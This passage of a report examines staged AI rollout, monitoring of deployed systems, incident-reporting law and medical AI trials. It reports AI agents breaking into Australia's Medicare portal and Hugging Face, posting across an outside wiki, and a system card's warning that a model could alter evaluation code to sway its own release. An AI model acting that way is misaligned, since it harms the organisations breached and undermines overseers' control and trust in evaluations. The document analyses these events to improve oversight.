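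A staged rollout can make slow harms easier to measure, because the people who have not yet received the system form a comparison group. A hospital could randomly choose which wards get the dosing system first, then compare them with the wards still waiting. A company that starts with its paying customers loses most of this benefit, because those customers differ from everyone else in too many other ways.

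Internal deployment is itself a risk, as METR has argued. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety test results, and argues from public documents that this work is largely unmonitored. OpenAI has since built Control Room, which addresses the lack of monitoring at that company. The risk of relying on models for such work is harder to address. The GPT-6.2 system card warns that a model could alter evaluation code or results, and that such changes might look like ordinary work. A model might then have influenced the evidence that decides its own release. People should check that evidence using tools and data that the model has had no chance to change. Internal use should also have its own gate, before the model gets access to anything important.

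AI Futures Notes argues that delaying public release can increase danger, because a company that has a powerful model to itself can use it to build a more powerful one. If the first model has harmful goals or serves only a few people, the next may too, and it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone debates releasing that model to the public. Delay also leaves the public, outside researchers and governments knowing less about what AI can do. The essay concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use, and that companies should ideally release models that can automate AI research before using them for that research.

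The essay calls its view tentative and concedes that delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, and that public release gives rival developers a research tool, which could speed up the whole field. The argument also assumes that internal models will soon do most AI research, so it doesn't apply to a hospital that tries a dosing tool on one ward before the next. Where it does apply, it supports putting gates on internal use but only weakly supports removing those on public release. By this standard, Anthropic's November measures are mixed. The pause on general releases widens the gap between what the company and the public have, while the delay in training and the 14-day wait also slow the company slightly.

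Restricted access also gives an advantage to those who receive it, and governments may choose who they are. OpenAI complied with the request about GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and network defenders. OpenAI loses sales from every week of delay, so it is not a neutral judge. But if the government doesn't choose the partners, the developer does, and it has its own favourites. Using a published test matters more than who makes the decision. A regulator that blocks any model that fails a stated standard treats all developers alike, and a company can appeal by producing evidence. A government that approves customers by name can reward its friends, and foreign hospitals may get access last, whatever the evidence about safety.

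None of these replies helps once a developer has published a model's parameters, because a stopping rule can't be enforced on the copies and users can remove the safeguards. Before publishing, a developer can still run the model on its own servers and take it through every earlier stage, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-2. But those stages test the model with its safeguards on. Before the final stage, the developer therefore has to determine whether the model would be tolerable without them, with the kind of safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed.

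## How are systems monitored in use, and what should a finding trigger?

Every stage of a rollout depends on somebody noticing when the system fails. Monitoring after deployment can reveal problems that no test covered. But severe failures are so rare that most alarms about them are false, and a true alarm helps only if someone acts on it. In 2026 OpenAI took almost a month to tell the Australian government about a break-in that it had already found in its own records.

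### Six things to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides monitoring into six categories (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The signals below are examples of what a hospital or grid operator could measure in each category.

| Category | What it covers | Example of a signal | A difficulty that the NIST report describes |
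|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of recommended doses that pharmacists change, by ward and software version | Correct answers for comparison often arrive late or never |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available and fast | Seconds between a line fault and the advice on the control-room screen | Logs are scattered across many machines |
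| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Share of deliberately wrong doses that doctors accept in drills | Little research exists on how people change as they use a system |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to open records or send commands outside the system's permissions | Some organisations lack staff who can recognise an attack on AI |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Share of reportable incidents that reach the regulator on time | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
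| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Rate of serious bleeds at hospitals that use the system, compared with similar hospitals that do not | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any single case |

A signal from one category can mislead unless it is checked against a signal from another. If pharmacists change fewer doses each month, the system may be improving, or the pharmacists may have stopped checking it carefully. Drills with deliberately wrong doses would help distinguish the two. Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if a hospital rewarded wards for changing few doses, it would soon learn very little from the number of changes.

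NIST gathered its evidence from 87 papers and three online workshops, held in April and May 2025 for federal staff, outside experts and members of its AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by category and by type of problem. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report usefully lists what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't show how common each difficulty is or how well organisations monitor their systems. The workshops predate the agent incidents of 2026.

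Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Across all six categories, participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, and one remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Other problems they named were the cost of monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff, and competitive pressure to release quickly.

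### Where the evidence comes from

Usage logs are the most detailed source. They can record each request, answer and tool call, and methods such as Deployment Simulation depend on these records. But a log usually ends when the session does. It may show that a doctor accepted a dose, but not that the patient bled two days later. To connect the two, the hospital has to link the log to the patient's records, which the supplier often cannot do. Rao and colleagues point out that developers may not know how customers use a model unless the customers tell them, and that privacy law or a contract can prevent customers from sharing their logs. If staff use a chatbot through personal accounts, the employer may have no log at all.

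Privacy also limits what a developer's own staff should read. Anthropic's Clio tool shows analysts aggregated patterns of use instead of individual conversations. Its creators, whom Rao and colleagues quote, acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. They also caution that Clio cannot establish what a user intended or show the full effects of AI on society, and that its findings may not apply to other systems. Aggregation is much better for detecting common uses than rare harms. If a tool reported only topics that appeared in at least 1,000 conversations, it would miss a dosing fault that affected 40 patients.

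Users can report that something seemed wrong even when the log looks normal. But one workshop participant warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people answer them. Other users don't know they can report a problem, or find it too much trouble. A rise in complaints is therefore a reason to investigate, but their number is a poor estimate of how many failures occurred.

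In a field study, researchers watch people work with the system and measure what happens to them afterwards. This is the best way to learn how advice changes decisions, but it is slow and covers few sites. One participant described waiting months for approval, even for studies exempt from the rules on human-subjects research. By then the supplier may have replaced the version the researchers wanted to study.

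Incident databases and companies' threat reports cover many more places, but selectively. Each database has its own criteria, and participants said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a count may rise only because journalists are paying more attention. Companies have better evidence about their own systems, but they choose what to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI had not made public. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They used its edit history to reconstruct the deleted pages. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company said the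 industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Let π be the share of sessions that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful sessions that a monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*].

Suppose that 100 of 10 million sessions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would barely improve this ratio, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would improve it to about one in 12.

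A second review can remove most of the false alarms. The table shows two hypothetical reviewers who each confirm 90 per cent of the true alarms. One wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms, and the other 20 per cent.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Second reviewer confirms 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 |
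| Second reviewer confirms 20% of false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 4% | 19 |

If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the 10,090 alarms take about 1,700 hours. If the 10 million sessions are one day's traffic, the company needs more than 200 full-time reviewers, who will spend nearly all their time reading the private conversations of people who did nothing wrong. A language model can review the alarms far more cheaply, but if it resembles the model behind the monitor, it may flag the same harmless sessions, and the result would be closer to the last row. A company could also have a model review every alarm and people review only those it confirms. In the better case, that leaves people 181 alarms, or about 30 hours of work.

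The second review also nearly doubles the number of harmful sessions the company misses, from 10 to 19, and an agent can do damage while the review is under way. Where a mistake could be severe, the first alarm should therefore trigger a low-impact, reversible response, such as pausing the session. In this example, that would interrupt only about one harmless session in a thousand.

The company will also find it hard to check that its monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful sessions. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions that the monitor had not flagged, they would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the ten it missed. They can plant known harmful examples, but the resulting estimate will probably be too high, as with planted faults in red teaming.

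Searching old records leads to the same problem on a larger scale. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing past agent activity. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. The review covered billions of runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would raise a million false alarms for every billion runs.

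A hospital has a much easier task because dangerous cases are 100 times more common. If its dosing system makes 50 recommendations a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, it makes about 18 dangerous recommendations a year. A monitor with the same accuracy as before would raise about 16 true alarms and 18 false ones in that time, and a pharmacist could check them all.

### From an alarm to a new test

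Workshop participants told NIST that it was often unclear what should happen after a monitor finds something and who has the power to act. The hospital's case shows that an organisation needs to settle both questions before the first alarm.

Suppose the system recommends doses for 50 patients with weak kidneys each week, and pharmacists normally change one of them, but this week they change three. The first step is triage, deciding how serious the finding is and how fast to respond. By chance alone, pharmacists would change three or more doses in about 8 per cent of weeks, or four times a year. Investigating four false alarms a year is a small burden compared with a fatal bleed. A pharmacist reads the three cases the same morning and sees that each dose was too high by about the same factor, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

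The pharmacist then switches off recommendations for patients with weak kidneys and leaves the system running for everyone else. If a recent update had caused the fault, rolling it back would be better. Either way, whoever is on duty must be able to act without waiting for a committee. Staff also save the logs and note the software version, since a hasty repair could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

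Next the hospital warns the doctors who received the wrong recommendations and checks on their patients. It also tells the supplier, because other hospitals may have the same fault. The hospital should send the first warning without waiting to find the cause, because even an incomplete warning can prevent another overdose, and the hospital can correct it later.

The supplier finds that the laboratory had changed the unit it uses to report kidney function. Correcting the unit conversion fixes the immediate fault, but the supplier should also look for other measurements that could fail in the same way. The three cases, with variations, become a test for every later version. The hospital runs the repaired system in shadow mode before switching it back on, and searches its old records for patients the fault affected before anyone noticed it.

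AI developers rarely commit to a response in this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders could not predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could fix much of the weakness with methods that others have already published.

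Existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It calls for stronger incentives and accountability. Its priorities include clear procedures for raising concerns inside an organisation, and monitoring that lets people intervene while an agent is still running. Outside scrutiny of an investigation also helps. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI worked with advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its findings, and then published a technical report.

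### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

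| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
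| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. But the portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the incident, and during that time anyone else could have used the same flaw.

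OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. It could reasonably have waited for those facts before writing a final report, but it should have sent a first warning sooner, since the agency could have taken the portal offline without knowing why the agent had acted as it did. Kwon accepted this, saying it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. The agency's own monitoring had apparently missed it for almost three months.

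Discovery was delayed for a different reason. OpenAI found the break-in only by searching old records, after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. Kwon said this had allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. In Britain, AISI had also moved faster. According to OpenAI, AISI identified its own agents' unauthorised activity on 28 July, after its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and told the public a week later.

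OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-ins at Australian government sites. Nobody outside the two companies can easily check how many cases these searches missed.

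### What the law requires developers to report

Three sets of rules give developers of the most advanced models a deadline for reporting serious incidents to public authorities.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |
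| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |

These deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in. If the law had covered the incident, a 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have brought the first report forward by two weeks, to 27 August.

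SB 53 probably did not cover it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says the duty applies to "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls. An agent that copies file names from a statistics portal doesn't obviously fit any of these. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack either, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

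According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI now wants a broader law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such a rule could have led to earlier discovery of the Medicare break-in, while a reporting deadline alone could not. It would also make OpenAI's competitors spend money on monitoring, as OpenAI has already begun to do.

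Little is publicly known about how well developers comply. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised annual summaries of the reports it receives, but only from January 2027, and the New York law has no record yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how to triage incident reports as one of the choices California faces early in carrying out SB 53. Large developers that fail to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation. They also risk a fine for breaking their own published safety policy, but a vague policy is hard to break, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

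The European rules may suit agents poorly for another reason. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and companies' responsibilities are easy to separate. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's data, and each company may see only part of an incident. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that regulators who check only occasionally are badly placed to oversee agents or intervene in their actions.

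Australia is still deciding what to require. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare case. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting them does not yet create a duty or set a start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

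An Australian law could go further than the other three sets of rules by requiring developers to warn the affected organisation directly, as well as the authorities. It would also need to specify whom developers must contact. Services Australia had a 24-hour security operations centre, but OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to a public inbox, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

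## What does medicine show about testing AI in real use?

Medicine is the civilian field best placed to test AI in real use. Clinics and hospitals see many similar cases, can often find out within days or weeks how a patient fared, and are used to randomised trials of new treatments. Researchers have used these advantages to study a sepsis alarm, chatbots that advise the public, and a language model that checks clinicians' work. In all three cases, a later and more realistic test gave a less favourable result than the earlier ones.

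### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It is a conventional statistical model, much simpler than a language model. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

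The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that Epic's sepsis model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised an alarm in about 840 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (33 per cent) and missed about 1,700. It also raised a false alarm in about 6,100 of the stays without sepsis (17 per cent).

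Part of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suspect that the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input also contributed to the gap. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by predicting what the doctor already knew.

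The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been right for some hospitals. Any hospital could have used its old records to measure the model's accuracy there before turning on alerts, but it could not have learned this from Epic's tests elsewhere.

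Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. The 2026 study tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. All four had kept the first version running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Across the health systems, the second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

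The second version still needs checking in each health system. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the alarm would have to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those settings, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged in the four health systems did not have sepsis. If a high score counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one true case.

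A live alarm can also distort its own evaluation. The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to do both, so some patients may have met the definition because of it. An alert may also lead to treatment that prevents organ damage, and a correct warning would then count as a false alarm. Recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the launch, which is mildly reassuring, although the two effects could have cancelled out. A silent trial avoids both problems because nobody sees the alerts. Neither study measured whether the alerts helped patients.

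### Chatbots that advise the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses.

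When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right response, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

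In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only about 69 per cent of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added any more symptoms. People also had trouble choosing among the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and at most about half of the people who had seen a relevant condition later named one. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

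Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. For some scenarios, the models scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the same condition, while people using the models scored below 20 per cent on the scenario itself. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. Deployment Simulation avoids part of this problem because it starts from real users' messages, but it cannot show what users do with the answer.

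Professionals may also fail to benefit from a good model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another, a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only slightly, and the model alone again did better. An organisation that adds a person to check a model's output should therefore not assume that the two together will do at least as well as the better one alone.

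The chatbot study has limits. The participants were not ill or frightened. Its data are also from late 2024, so newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But the study revealed a serious weakness without putting a patient at risk, and a developer could run the same kind of experiment before release.

### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit, but the clinician makes every decision. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and red for a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge.

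*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. The researchers randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to an AI tool. For the others, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

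| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement after the first month to active rollout. At first, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as those who could not see them, in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. Managers then explained the tool's value, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues, and the share among clinicians with the tool fell to 20 per cent. The table cannot isolate the effect of coaching because Penda also revised the warnings and sped up the software during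 the first month. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap.

Penda had missed the slow software in its own tests. Staff who sat with clinicians noticed that answers were arriving too late, because response times had risen as more people used the tool at once. Engineers could have found this beforehand by simulating heavy traffic. It would have been harder to predict that some clinicians wrote their notes only after sending the patient to collect the medicine, when a warning could no longer change the prescription.

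The study did not show that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60 per cent of patients did not answer the call. Patients' own reports may also be a poor measure of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

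The error figures are uncertain too. The physicians graded notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Two physicians grading the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance would predict. When OpenAI's models did the grading, the reduction in treatment errors was 19 to 22 per cent, larger than the physicians found, possibly because the models gave better grades to the kind of notes that another OpenAI model had encouraged.

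OpenAI funded this study, supplied the model, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are co-authors. Random allocation and blinded grading protect against some forms of bias, but a company with a product to sell should not be the only source of such evidence.

### The randomised trial that followed

A more independent test of almost the same tool began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

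The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned emergency care and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the result probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group but under 9 per cent of those in the other group. The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

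As in the first study, graders found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. Patients' health did not clearly improve, however, and several things could explain this. Without the tool, about 98 per cent of patients already avoided treatment failure, so there was little room to improve. This time nobody encouraged clinicians to follow the advice. Experts judged about 92 per cent of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only a fifth of them in full. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used the tool in the earlier study and kept good habits from it.

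No serious harm in the trial appeared to come from the tool. By the rule of three, finding no such harm in 4,693 patients rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a rate just below that limit would still mean roughly 250 serious harms annually. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

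A trial large enough to detect a change in deaths and hospital admissions would be hard to run. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the event rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent patients. Deaths and admissions affected about 0.4 per cent of the comparison group. To detect a fall to 0.3 per cent, each group would need about 55,000 patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and the trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5, which would bring the total for both groups to about 164,000. At the pace of this trial, enrolment would take about four years. Agweyu and colleagues report a similar estimate of more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

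The model would be long out of date by the end of such a trial. Even this one enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, the month OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model might do better, but this trial cannot show whether it would. Other trials will add evidence on different settings, including another registered randomised trial described in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026).

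### From old records to surveillance

These studies are part of a sequence in which each stage exposes patients to more risk and provides evidence that the previous stage could not.

| Stage | What it can establish | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Accuracy on a hospital's past cases | Michigan's test of the first Epic model | Whether the system works on live data |
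| Silent trial | Accuracy on new cases, with no effect on care | The first Epic model running beside the second | How staff respond to the advice |
| Small supervised use | Practical faults, and how people use the advice | Penda's first month with the tool | All but very large effects on patients |
| Controlled trial | Whether the system changes care or health | The 2026 trial at Penda | Rare harms, slow effects and later versions |
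| Surveillance | New faults and changes over time | Penda's reports of patient safety incidents | Often, whether the system was the cause |

Organisations do not always follow this order. Penda put an earlier version of its tool into live use in 2024, then had its staff review 100 cases. They found no unsafe advice, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

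A silent trial can raise an ethical problem. In Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit with a clinician who could not see the tool's warnings. The tool had produced several red alerts, and reviewers later judged that the death might have been preventable. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance whether anyone will read the hidden warnings and which ones would justify interrupting the trial. Each interruption weakens the comparison, but ignoring a warning that someone had read and believed would be hard to defend.

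In 2022, an international group of experts published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first small, supervised live tests of AI that supports clinical decisions, before a large trial. Researchers who follow it report how people used the system, how often they agreed with it, which errors occurred and how the system changed during the study. At this stage, Penda discovered that clinicians were ignoring good warnings. A team that went straight from a silent trial to a large controlled one might have spent its budget testing a tool that few people used. Following DECIDE-AI does not show that a system is safe, because the guideline covers only what researchers report.

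Regulators' rules for the last stage are less settled. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices since 1995, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the agency's move from considering a special approval route for adaptive software to overseeing products throughout their life. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. One reason, according to 24x7's *FDA Seeks Public Comment on Real-World AI Medical Device Performance*, was "performance drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as clinical practice or other conditions change.

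The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. It shows that the agency takes the problem seriously, but it does not tell hospitals what to measure. In its reply, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of resources for monitoring, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. Focusing on risk is sensible, but the Epic model shows that a simple tool can be in hundreds of hospitals before anyone outside the company has checked it. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial took place without the regulator's oversight.

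### What other fields can copy

Other fields can copy medicine's practice of testing people and the model together. The grid operator could give engineers simulated faults and randomly choose which engineers receive the system's advice. This wouldn't require a real blackout, and the operator could use the simulator to calculate which decisions were right. Other fields can also copy local testing, because a threshold that suits one network or control room may not suit another. They can also run the old version silently beside the new one, at least where advice on one case doesn't change the next case.

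Tests should also cover rollout. Penda's clinicians responded differently to the same warnings once managers began coaching them, so results from a closely supported pilot may not hold in a department that receives only the software. An organisation should test the tool with the level of support it can maintain.

Medicine's measurement of outcomes is much harder for other fields to copy. The Kenyan trial needed thousands of similar patients, a result within two weeks and a panel that could agree on what counted as failure, and its results still left unclear whether the tool had a modest benefit. Grid operators have too few regional blackouts, and command staffs too few crises, to run such a trial. A command staff could still have experts grade its officers' written assessments with and without AI, as the physicians graded the notes at Penda. But in Kenya better notes did not clearly improve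 patients' health, and a command staff would have no equivalent of the trial's follow-up calls to check whether better assessments led to better outcomes.

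## How can AI be evaluated for military and diplomatic decisions?

Military and diplomatic decisions lack most of the conditions that made the medical trials possible. An army or a foreign ministry can test an AI system's software, how officials use the system and how well it resists attack, but has no good way to measure whether the system leads to better decisions in a crisis.

### Why crises resist testing

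Crises are rare and differ in their leaders, weapons and grievances, so a good record in past crises is a weak guide to performance in the next one.

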